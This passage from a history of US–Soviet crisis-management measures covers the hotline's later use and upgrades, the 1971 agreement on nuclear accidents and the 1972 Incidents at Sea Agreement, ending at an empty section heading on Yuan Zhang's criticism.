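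The exchange did give Washington a reason to check what it was telling Moscow. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told Israel's ambassador that the United States had passed Israel's report of a ceasefire to the Russians. He said the report had better be correct, or American credibility with the Russians would suffer.

### Later crises

The line then went unused for four years. Smithsonian Magazine reports that President Richard Nixon used it during the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, and again when Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974. Jimmy Carter used it once, over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and Ronald Reagan several times, over Lebanon and Poland.

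Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent the best-known Soviet threat of October 1973 through Dobrynin, his ambassador in Washington, rather than over the hotline. His letter warned Nixon that Moscow might act alone to enforce a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt. Nixon's advisers put American forces on alert that night.

In December 1979 Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. Carter publicly called this false, because the president who had supposedly invited them had been killed in the Soviet takeover. A fast and private line does not ensure that the messages sent over it are true.

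Some of the most dangerous moments produced no known hotline message. *Call me maybe*, a review of hotlines that Christian Ruhl wrote for the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, cites the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer, which the Soviet Union apparently misread as preparation for an attack. It also cites March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and Pakistan prepared to retaliate. The two countries had a hotline but reportedly did not use it. China has also repeatedly failed to answer American calls in crises.

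Ruhl doubts a story that Moscow used the hotline in December 1984 to warn Washington of a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg and crashed in Finland. Ruhl traced the story through Ball's work to a British tabloid. If true, it would be an almost perfect example of what the hotline was for.

### From teleprinter to email

The two governments had agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits. Reagan proposed adding facsimile in May 1983, after a study Congress had ordered on ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Negotiators met in Moscow and Washington over the following year and concluded the agreement on 17 July 1984. The equipment went into service in 1986. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, which reproduces the agreement's text, facsimile was much faster than the teleprinters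 and let leaders send maps, charts and drawings. A map would have been useful on 10 June 1967, when Johnson and Kosygin were arguing about where the Israeli army was.

The encryption worked like the one-time tapes of 1963, except that the random data now came from a floppy disk. The United States supplied the security devices and facsimile machines, and the Soviet Union paid for them. The Americans were also to supply the key material for both sides until the Soviets could produce their own. This was a considerable concession by the Soviet government, which had insisted on making its own keys twenty years earlier.

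The old teleprinter circuits closed in 1988, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A fibre-optic system with email opened on 1 January 2008, and the two governments merged the earlier agreements into one that year. In 2013 operators at both ends were still testing the link every hour. Simon and Simon say it had gained chat and video by the time they wrote. It is unclear from public sources whether the two presidents were using the link in 2026, or how well it worked. The United States sent its 2016 warning about election interference through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, not the hotline as some reports said.

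### Signals, decisions and the problem of proof

Some argue that the hotline is valuable because using it signals urgency and a wish to cooperate, whatever the message contains. They note that leaders kept using it after ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster. In a 2020 article, Simon and Simon went further and argued that a leader who uses the hotline treats his opponent as trustworthy, which encourages the opponent to act that way. Ruhl objects that they offered little evidence for this theory and seem to have chosen crises in which the two sides cooperated.

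Kosygin's behaviour in 1967 is mixed evidence on whether using the hotline was itself a signal. Late on 6 June he used the line to tell Johnson that Moscow had accepted the ceasefire resolution. Johnson already knew this, so the message makes more sense as a gesture of goodwill than as information. But two weeks after the war, Kosygin turned down Johnson's proposal for yearly summits, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. Simon and Simon conclude from the whole week of the war that Moscow treated the line as one diplomatic tool among many, which would mean that using it did not signal much.

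The rival claim is that messages on the line change decisions. The best evidence is the Soviet inquiry about American planes, and Kosygin's prompt message to Nasser about the Liberty also supports it. Simon and Simon are more doubtful about using the line to negotiate. They argue that written exchanges between heads of government are cumbersome and can move faster than other ways of gathering information. On 10 June, for example, a KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch on how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. The crisis was ending before he could report back.

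No one can know how the crisis of June 1967 would have gone without the hotline. Neither government has published a full list of the hotline's uses, and officials may prefer to declassify the episodes that went well. Friendlier relations could also lead two governments both to set up a hotline and to settle their crises peacefully, in which case the hotline would get credit for outcomes that the better relations produced.

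Ruhl classed 85.7 per cent of the 1967 messages as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. These percentages correspond to 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21, one more than the usual count. They describe what the senders seem to have intended, and Ruhl accepts that an attempt to manage a crisis may not succeed. He proposes wargames in which researchers randomly assign hotlines to some teams and not others. He knew of no such experiment when he wrote, though a game with 100 to 200 players might cost only $25,000 to $50,000.

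He thinks that most of the value may lie in a use that nobody has tested, which is stopping a nuclear war after it has begun. His illustration assumes a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. A limited war kills a million people and an all-out war a billion, and one war in five escalates from the first to the second. Suppose that a hotline able to survive the early attacks prevented one in a thousand of those escalations, which would cut the chance from 20 to 19.98 per cent. The expected saving is then

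0.01 × 0.0002 × 999,000,000 ≈ 2,000 lives a year.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, so the calculation shows only that a very small effect would be worth having. A hotline that raised the risk of escalation by the same amount, perhaps by carrying a threat at the wrong moment, would cause as many deaths as one that lowered it would prevent, and Ruhl says he is unsure whether hotlines raise or lower the risk. The existing link might not last long enough in a war to have either effect. Ball warned in 1991 that its designers had not built it to survive one, and its terminals are in two capitals that would be among the first targets.

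## The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which obliges each government to tell the other about certain nuclear accidents and alarms. The 1963 hotline memorandum had left leaders free to stay silent in an emergency. Even under the 1971 agreement, the government that had the accident usually decided whether it had to be reported.

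### An offshoot of SALT

No single crisis produced the agreement. The superpowers' last tense exchange over the hotline had taken place four years earlier. The best-known accident had happened before that, in January 1966, when an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, but there was no nuclear explosion.

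The subject came up instead in the early sessions of SALT, alongside the main talks on limiting missiles. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, these discussions showed that both governments worried about accidental war. The delegations then set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. By the summer of 1971 they had settled the main issues and sent draft agreements to their governments. Both agreements took effect on the day they were signed.

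That account leaves out the bargaining. In early July 1970, during the Vienna round of the talks, Moscow sent a note to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, proposing to move ahead on the two subjects where the delegations had found common ground and leave limits on offensive weapons for later. The two subjects were the danger of war through accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. On 7 July Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told Kissinger that the foreign ministers might sign an agreement later that summer.

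Kissinger turned down the partial deal two days later. According to his record of the conversation, published by the State Department, he told Dobrynin that Nixon would not limit ABM systems without also limiting offensive missiles. The Soviet Union had recently started work on more missile sites, and Kissinger argued that an ABM limit alone would expose American missiles to a first strike. He was willing in principle to discuss accidental war.

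The two governments signed the agreement almost fifteen months later. As with the hotline in 1963, they had taken the accident measures out of a larger negotiation and signed them first. The treaty limiting ABM systems followed in May 1972.

### The Soviet proposal on provocative attacks

Moscow had wanted more than notification. At a concert in Vienna, Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, handed a note to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith. Kissinger told Dobrynin on 9 July that the note seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" between the two countries against others that committed provocative acts. Moscow presumably feared that a third country might set off a nuclear weapon and draw the superpowers into war, perhaps because each blamed the other for the explosion.

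Kissinger's record of that conversation does not name the third country, but it was probably China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. The index to the U.S. Department of State volume on SALT lists three documents on provocative attacks under "China", which suggests that American officials discussed the idea with China in mind. Nixon made a similar connection in June 1970, when Kissinger reported to him that the Soviets wanted to limit ABM systems to defence against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant!" and "China" beside that sentence, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

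Kissinger did not expect the technical means of notification about accidents to cause much trouble, but he thought the joint arrangements Moscow was suggesting would significantly change the postwar international order. In May, Washington had already told Smith's delegation to revise a draft statement so that it would not imply a joint system for dealing with accidental or unauthorised launches.

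Dobrynin gave way quickly. He said that he'd had doubts about the wording himself, that the delegation in Vienna had drafted it, and that Moscow would drop any clause that Washington found offensive. But he also said that an agreement on provocative attack was politically important to the Soviet Union, and such an agreement seems to have had little possible content without the clause. His claim that the delegation had written the note also fits poorly with his statement to Kissinger two days earlier that Soviet leaders had instructed Semenov to concentrate on accidental and provocative attacks for a while. Moscow may have been testing how far Washington would go, with an explanation prepared in case it refused.

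Without refusing outright, Kissinger said that Nixon had read the note with the greatest care and thought a matter of such political importance belonged at a higher level than SALT. He then used the note to press for a summit meeting that year. He had good reason not to accept the idea, because Washington was trying to improve relations with Beijing. In June he had told Dobrynin that the United States would continue talking to the Chinese, and in July 1971 Nixon announced he would visit China.

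The agreement the two governments signed eleven weeks later does not commit them to joint action against anyone. Its preamble describes reducing nuclear risk as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country", which could reassure Beijing as well as America's allies. If an unidentified weapon exploded, the two governments would have to warn each other about it, but each could then respond as it chose.

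### What the articles require

The official summary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, groups the duties into safeguards, immediate notification and advance notice of launches. The table lists the articles that create duties and shows how much room each leaves for judgement.

| Article | Duty | When it applies | What the government decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use | Always | Which improvements are necessary |
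| 2 | Notify immediately; try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Whether the incident could create a risk of nuclear war |
| 3 | Notify immediately | Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with them or their communications | Whether the event could create a risk of nuclear war |
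| 4 | Notify in advance | A planned missile launch that goes beyond national territory towards the other country | How far in advance, and in how much detail |
| 5 | Act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation | Other unexplained nuclear incidents | Which actions would do that, and whether to send or request information |
| 6 | Use mainly the hotline for urgent messages | A situation needs prompt clarification | Which channel to use for everything else |
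| 7 | Hold consultations | Questions about carrying out the agreement, or possible amendments | When to meet, since both must agree |

Article 4 is the most precise. It requires advance notice of a planned missile launch only if the missile will fly beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country. The government planning the launch knows the route beforehand, so it can tell whether the missile will cross its border. The other government can also check, because a radar or satellite may detect an unannounced launch. The phrase "in the direction of" is still somewhat vague. A missile fired from California to the middle of the Pacific flies roughly westwards, and it is debatable whether that counts as towards the Soviet Union.

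The first article requires each government to maintain its safeguards and to improve them "as it deems necessary", so a government that thinks its safeguards are good enough has only to maintain them. The article sets no common standard and provides for no inspection. Both governments would probably have rejected either one, since an inspector who learned how a weapon is protected against unauthorised use would also learn something about how to disable it.

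The duties to give immediate warning apply only to incidents that "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The Palomares accident would probably not have met this condition, because there was little chance that Moscow would mistake a plane crash in Spain for an attack. A government could lose a bomb at sea or have a fire in a missile silo without having to tell the other. The condition makes sense for an agreement about preventing war rather than about nuclear safety in general. But it leaves the decision about whether to warn to the government with the most reason to keep quiet, at a moment when it may not yet know what happened.

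Another drawback of reporting an alarm under Article 3 is that the report gives away information. A government that reports unidentified objects on its radar reveals something about what the radar can detect. If it reports interference, it may be telling the people it suspects of jamming that the jamming worked. But a government that thinks it may be under attack badly needs to hear that it isn't, and asking may be the quickest way to find out.

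The negotiators could have reduced the room for judgement by listing the incidents that count. But they would then have had to argue over each type of accident, and a long list would have forced both governments to disclose more about their weapons. The Americans had similarly chosen not to define "emergency" in their 1962 proposal for the hotline.

### An accidental detonation, step by step

To see how the agreement would apply, suppose that in 1972 a Soviet nuclear warhead explodes by accident in a storage depot in the Soviet Union, and American sensors detect the flash.

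1. The Soviet government decides whether the explosion could create a risk of nuclear war. If it thinks so, it must notify Washington immediately. In a quiet month it might conclude that an explosion deep inside its own territory is a domestic matter, and then Article 2 requires nothing.
2. Because the situation needs prompt clarification, the message should go over the hotline. The duty falls on the Soviet government as a whole, and the agreement does not name an official to carry it out. The hotline carries messages between heads of government, so officials would probably want the Soviet leader's approval first.
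3. The agreement does not prescribe what the message must contain. A single sentence reporting an explosion would arguably be enough. A useful message would also give the time and place, state that the warhead was Soviet and that nobody had ordered its use, and add that Soviet forces were not preparing an attack.
4. The Soviet government must also make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. It is too late for that with this warhead. The duty has more force when a weapon is damaged or missing, or is in the wrong hands.
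5. Washington has a duty too. To the Americans the flash is an unexplained incident, so if they see a risk of war in it they must notify Moscow, even though the weapon isn't theirs. They can also ask Moscow what happened, although there is no explicit duty to answer a question.

In this case the message has a good chance of working, because a warhead that explodes in its owner's depot does not look much like an attack on the United States, and Washington would have time to wait for an explanation.

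An unauthorised launch would be much harder to handle. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. The hotline messages of June 1967 for which the operators' times survive took between 10 and 43 minutes to get from the Soviet terminal to President Johnson. Before sending a warning, officers would also have to discover the launch, reach the Soviet leader and draft a text. The warning might arrive a few minutes before the missile or after it had landed.

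Washington would also have to decide whether to believe it. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would have good reason to call its first missile an accident, and the agreement provides no way to check. The best evidence would be the number of missiles. A claim of accident would be plausible for a single missile, because a surprise attack with only one would leave the other side able to retaliate with almost everything it has. If there were fifty, Washington would probably give little weight to a message on the hotline.

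### New circuits for the hotline

The working group on communications produced a separate agreement, signed on the same day, to modernise the hotline. According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the two governments would add two satellite circuits and set up several terminals in each country.

Both changes dealt with weaknesses that had already appeared. The original cable crossed several countries and could be cut by an accident in any of them, and a Finnish farmer once cut it by accident. A satellite circuit avoids that route. During the Six-Day War, the only American terminal was at the Pentagon, and McNamara had to have the line extended to the White House. Having several terminals would avoid that problem, and the link could keep working if one failed.

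The accident agreement made these improvements more important because, under Article 6, the hotline became the main channel for the urgent warnings each government had promised to send. A warning that had to arrive within minutes would be useless if the line was down. Less urgent messages, such as advance notice of a missile test, could go through an embassy.

The satellite circuits reportedly entered service in 1978, more than six years after the signing. Engineers had opened the original link in ten weeks, but they used existing lines and equipment.

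### The 1985 understanding and the question of compliance

The Accidents Measures Agreement has no end date and created no organisation to oversee it. Article 7 provides only for consultations when both governments want them. From 1972, the two governments could also meet in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up to review how they were carrying out the SALT agreements.

In June 1985 the two governments signed a "common understanding" on the 1971 agreement, and another on the ABM treaty, at a session of that commission in Geneva. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* quotes an unnamed official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who said that the understandings "break no new ground" and that the two sides had clarified some of the terms in the ABM treaty. On that description, the understanding about accidents maintained the 1971 agreement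 without adding a new commitment. Officials were still working on the agreement fourteen years after it was signed, when relations between the two governments were poor.

Public sources do not make clear whether the Soviet Union ever reported a nuclear accident under Article 2. Any urgent report should have gone over the hotline, and neither government has published a full list of hotline messages. If the Soviet Union never reported an accident, that would not prove a violation. There may have been no Soviet accident that carried a risk of war, or officials may have failed to recognise the risk. They may also have recognised it and kept quiet. An outsider could not easily tell these cases apart, because the duty to report depends on what officials believed at the time.

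Some parts of the agreement are easier to check than others. Each government could compare the launches it detected with the notices it received. An accident inside the other country might leave a trace, such as a flash or radioactive dust, but only if it was large. No outsider could judge whether a government had improved its safeguards as much as it thought necessary. Both governments did at least reaffirm their obligations under the 1971 agreement when they signed a further agreement, on notifying each other of missile launches, in May 1988. The reaffirmation is in the preamble, in the copy published by Russian Life (2009).

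## The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships were colliding in peacetime while the SALT delegations were discussing possible nuclear accidents. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), which set rules for how their warships and military aircraft behave when they meet on or above the high seas (the waters outside any country's territorial sea). The agreement also gives the two navies a direct way to complain to each other and requires them to meet every year. It does not limit the size of either fleet.

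### Collisions and near misses

In the first two decades after the Second World War, most naval incidents happened near the Soviet coast. That changed in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Navy began sending ships to every ocean. According to a paper by the naval historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Soviet crews aimed weapons at American carrier groups, dazzled them with searchlights, fired flares and manoeuvred dangerously while the Americans were launching aircraft or taking on supplies.

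The Americans behaved in much the same way. Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, called these encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken", and he had played it himself against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962. He admitted that both sides played it, although official American statements always blamed the Russians. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, complained that American warplanes shadowed cargo ships to intimidate them. The Soviets protested particularly about jets flying low over ships.

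The American public learned of the problem in May 1967. On 10 May, the destroyer USS Walker and a Soviet destroyer collided in the Sea of Japan, where the Walker was sailing with a group of ships hunting submarines. Washington protested at once to the Soviet chargé d'affaires. The next day a second Soviet destroyer hit the Walker, and Washington protested again. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to review its options, including letting the navy open fire when Soviet ships challenged it in this way. President Johnson proposed talks instead.

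Aircraft were dangerous too. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low over American ships near the carrier USS Essex. Soviet commanders far away might not have known at first whether the Americans had shot it down. Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021), in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, say a series of near misses that year led the State and Defense Departments to press harder for a formal agreement. The two navies had been discussing the subject informally since 1966.

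### Why Moscow accepted in November 1970

On 16 April 1968, eleven months after the Walker collisions, Washington proposed talks on safety at sea. (The Federation of American Scientists' summary gives March, but Winkler gives an exact date and cites a State Department record.) Moscow did not answer. In August, Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, warned the deputy secretary of defence about the risk of further incidents and the apparent lack of Soviet interest.

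The Soviet government answered on 10 November 1970, when Georgi Korniyenko of the foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that it was ready to talk. The evening before, the British aircraft carrier Ark Royal had collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Mediterranean, with loss of life on the Soviet ship. The collision probably did not prompt the answer, although Klosson mentioned it to Washington as a possible reason. In his paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, Winkler dismisses the idea, arguing that no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly. His notes on the American proposal also cite the record of a conversation with a Soviet diplomat in August 1970, so officials were apparently discussing the subject more than ten weeks before the collision.

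Klosson had another theory, that the Soviets might want to make up for the ill feeling they had caused by detaining two American generals and a Turkish colonel. The officers' plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia in a storm in October, and Moscow had held them for almost three weeks. Korniyenko and Klosson met because of that case, just as Moscow was releasing the officers. Winkler believes the case gave Moscow a convenient moment to announce something it already wanted for other reasons.

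One of those reasons may have been the inexperience of the Soviet Navy's own captains. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation, met a young Soviet commander whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain took Congdon aside and explained that the navy had grown very fast and had given its new missile cruisers to young officers trained on the new weapons, instead of retraining older men who had spent their careers in coastal craft. He said that some of the young officers lacked maturity and skill in handling ships, and that the navy had invited the Americans partly to put some controls in place. Congdon recalled this two decades later, and the captain may have just been excusing the young commander's nerves. But the explanation fits the Soviet negotiators' request for a simple minimum distance, which a nervous captain could apply.

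Moscow also had more ships to protect. Its merchant fleet had grown from two million tons of capacity at the end of the war to more than thirteen million by the start of the 1970s, and the Western navies could threaten it anywhere. The agreement was still under negotiation in the spring of 1972 when, according to Kissinger's memoirs, the American government considered harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba, after a North Vietnamese offensive.

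The Soviet Navy also had a more selfish motive. It ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and an agreement would make it the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. When the American delegation landed in Moscow, its hosts promised that it would not face the usual obstructions because the navy was running the visit. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, suggested that a bilateral agreement also made the Soviet fleet look like an equal of the US Navy, which it was not. Winkler accepts all these motives without ranking them.

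### Two rounds of talks

Korniyenko had proposed meeting in early 1971, but the Americans were not ready until October. In the table, the dates of the American studies come from the memoranda that ordered them, *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (National Security Council, 1971) and *National Security Study Memorandum 140* (Kissinger, 1971), and the dates of Nixon's decisions come from the Nixon Library.

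| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| American proposal | 16 April 1968 | – |
| Soviet acceptance | 10 November 1970 | 938 |
| Nixon orders a study of the American position | 19 February 1971 | 101 |
| Nixon's decision on the talks | 26 May 1971 | 96 |
| First round in Moscow | about 12 October 1971 | 139 |
| Nixon orders a second study | 11 November 1971 | 30 |
| Nixon's decision on a second round | 11 February 1972 | 92 |
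| Signature in Moscow | 25 May 1972 | 104 |

The whole process took 1,500 days, but the delegations met for only about eighteen of them. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, reports two sessions of nine days each and attributes the speed of the talks to naval officers discussing practical matters away from political attention. Most of the delay came from Soviet silence before the talks, but after November 1970 it was largely because the US government needed time to agree on its own position.

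Sources differ on the dates of both rounds. The first round began in about the second week of October 1971, although the Federation of American Scientists dates it to 1 October. Winkler writes that the American delegation visited Leningrad during the round, on the weekend of 16 and 17 October. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute places the round in the week when the two governments announced Nixon's visit to Moscow, which they did on 12 October, according to the State Department volume *Soviet Union, October 1971–May 1972*. The Federation dates the second round, in Washington, to 17 May 1972. That date is more likely to be near the round's end than its beginning, because a nine-day session starting then would have lasted until the day of the signing in Moscow.

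John Warner, then under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation. At the end of the first round, he and his Soviet counterpart signed an understanding that still needed both governments' approval. Kissinger reported to Nixon that it met all the major American objectives. The Soviets cared most about encounters between aircraft, but they had agreed to put off that subject because Warner's instructions did not allow him to discuss it. Warner expected them to withhold final approval until they won a concession on aircraft in a second round.

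In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who worked on Soviet affairs for Kissinger, recommended a study before any second round of talks. He personally favoured a more formal agreement, but he wanted the American position to protect "operational and intelligence interests". The study had to cover American military flights near Soviet aircraft and ships, and suggest a form for the agreement, such as an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments. In the end the two governments made an executive agreement.

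The summit gave the negotiators a deadline. Warner, by then secretary of the navy, and Gorshkov signed INCSEA there. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements signed at the summit, and the treaty on anti-ballistic missiles overshadowed it. The Soviets had given up their demand for fixed distances in return for a promise that they could raise it again later.

### How the rules work at sea

INCSEA builds on the ordinary rules for preventing collisions, which sailors call the rules of the road. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the ship that has the other on its right must give way, and the other must keep its course and speed, so each captain can predict what the other will do. The agreement commits both navies to following these rules and staying "well clear to avoid risk of collision" (quoted in Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area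 Annex*).

A hostile captain could still use the rules of the road to cause trouble. An aircraft carrier launching planes has to steam steadily into the wind. A destroyer could move ahead of the carrier and to its right, then try to claim the right of way, forcing the carrier's captain to stop the launch and turn or risk a collision. INCSEA therefore forbids manoeuvres that interfere with the other navy's formations. The destroyer may still watch the carrier, but only from a position that lets the carrier hold its course. Both navies must also avoid manoeuvring in areas of heavy shipping.

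The agreement requires a ship that is watching another to keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. Alexander Klimburg, who wrote the opposing half of the paper by Bahney and colleagues, explains that sailors use "embarrassing" to mean forcing another ship into an evasive movement that may put it or other ships in danger.

INCSEA forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other navy's ships. Mistaking a simulated attack for a real one is the most dangerous kind of misreading. A crew practising an attack looks exactly like a crew about to fire, and the other ship's captain may have only seconds to decide which it is. Ships also may not launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges, since a searchlight at night can blind the people steering. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with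 great caution, and may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

The remaining rules cover what the navies tell each other. Ships manoeuvring near each other use accepted international signals, so captains without a common language can announce their intentions. A ship must also warn others when submarines are exercising nearby. For planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, the two sides normally give three to five days' notice, similar to the advance notice of missile launches in the 1971 agreement.

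Each crew can see or photograph most of what the other does, so the rules need no inspectors. Bahney and colleagues consider this one reason such measures have been easier to carry out at sea than they would be in computer networks. Compliance with the 1971 duty to report nuclear accidents is much harder to check.

### Distances and submarines

The Soviet negotiators wanted a minimum distance that ships and aircraft would have to keep from each other. The Americans had two reasons to refuse. First, an equal distance for both navies would have limited American intelligence gathering more than Soviet. American warships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports and let the public on board, so Soviet agents could look at them closely there, but Soviet ships were much less accessible and the US Navy had to study them at sea. Second, governments were negotiating a new law of the sea, and Washington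 feared setting a precedent, because a zone around a warship that others may not enter closes part of the high seas to them, at least temporarily.

American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal was probably harmless and addressed a real concern. Its main advantage would have been clarity. A captain can measure whether he is 500 metres from another ship, but two captains may honestly disagree about whether that distance is safe. But a fixed distance can't take account of speed or weather. A captain could also steer towards a ship that was watching him and then accuse it of entering his zone, and in the 1970s the crews might have had trouble proving who was right.

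The disagreement continues. Moss, a Naval War College historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the time may have come to set distances for encounters that involve aircraft, because radar, satellite navigation and good cameras now make them easy to measure and document. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. At that speed it could have reached the ship in about seven tenths of a second. American commanders must defend their ships if they see hostile intent, but a general duty of caution does not specify, for them or for the pilot, when a close pass becomes a threat.

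INCSEA has no rules for encounters between submarines. Smith says that the Americans insisted on leaving them out but gives no reason. The most likely reason is secrecy. A submarine following another is useful only as long as the other crew doesn't know it is there, so its captain can't send signals or report an incident without revealing his presence. A Soviet captain who never detected an American submarine could not have complained that it came too close. Such rules would have been hard to enforce and would have restricted an activity that the US Navy valued. As a result, the agreement left out vessels that might be carrying nuclear missiles.

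### Complaints and yearly reviews

Before 1972, governments responded to collisions with formal protests, as happened twice with the Walker. Under INCSEA, the two navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent them at the embassies. Complaints can then be handled without a public quarrel, and they reach a sailor who knows what the ship could have done differently. Once a year, delegations from both navies meet to review the incidents, alternating between the two countries.

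The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Vice Admiral John Weinel told his American delegation not to boast, not to try to find out secrets, and to be completely honest. The Soviet delegation arrived without its luggage, which the airline had failed to transfer in New York. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel answered, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev told people for the rest of the visit that Weinel was an honest man.

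That review led to a protocol, signed on 22 May 1973, in which each government promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The original agreement had covered only the two militaries. The protocol addressed a Soviet complaint about American jets, and it mattered more to Moscow because its merchant fleet was growing.

The reviews also survived a downturn in relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, an American landing ship, the USS Harlan County, was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché. Two more incidents followed. Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review planned for 12 May.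 A legal adviser argued that the Soviets might then claim that Washington had broken the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule but refused the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

A more serious test came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, KAL 007, killing everyone on board. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The US Navy protested through the INCSEA channel, and according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, the harassment stopped. At the next review, the Soviet delegates talked openly about what their ships had done. This is the best evidence that the channel changed behaviour, because the complaint was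 specific and the response came soon afterwards. But the account comes from the American side, and Moscow may have had other reasons to call off its ships.

Bahney and colleagues argue that INCSEA could not have come about without détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. The long Soviet silence before 1970 supports their argument. But keeping the agreement going took much less goodwill than making it. The reviews continued after détente had ended, and INCSEA became the only direct contact between the two militaries.

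### Did incidents become rarer?

John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become far less common than before the agreement. Winkler says the number fell substantially in the first ten years. Neither gives yearly figures. Winkler's later history, *Incidents at Sea*, lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart, but a total doesn't show whether incidents became less frequent after 1972.

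Even a clear drop in incidents would not prove that the agreement caused it. The war in Vietnam had brought many American and Soviet ships close together, and it ended soon after the signing. Young Soviet captains gained experience. Relations were also better for part of the 1970s, which could have made both navies more careful without any rules.

The 1980s are more informative because several of these explanations no longer applied. In his dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, Winkler says that changes in American policy and strategy brought the two fleets into greater contact just as relations worsened. Better relations could not explain good behaviour in those years, and more contact should have produced more incidents. Yet he found that ships and aircraft continued to behave correctly, with small exceptions. He also concluded that the navy-to-navy channel changed conduct more successfully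 than ordinary diplomacy had.

Lehman said in 1983 that when one type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting and it stopped. He said the Soviets also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was not a neutral witness, since he was defending his own navy's agreement, but he was admitting that the Americans had also needed to change.

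Winkler writes that the agreement passed its first major test in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, seventeen months after it was signed. The American and Soviet navies both had ships in the Mediterranean while Washington put its forces on alert, but they did not fight. Neither government wanted a naval battle, even without the agreement, so its rules deserve credit only for making an accidental one less likely.

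### The Black Sea in 1988

In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American warships in the Black Sea. INCSEA was meant to prevent such collisions, but it did not apply in the waters where this one took place.

The Americans had deliberately sailed through Soviet territorial waters as part of a programme to challenge what Washington considered excessive claims to the sea. They were exercising the right of innocent passage, which lets a foreign ship cross such waters if it does nothing harmful. The two governments disagreed about where and how that right applied to warships. INCSEA could not settle the question because it covers only waters outside the territorial sea and is based on the premise that both ships have a right to be there.

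Afterwards the governments negotiated a common interpretation of the law on innocent passage. The collision is weak evidence against INCSEA's rules, since both crews did what their governments wanted. But it shows that such an agreement can do little when a government decides to use its ships to make a political point.

### Yuan Zhang's criticism

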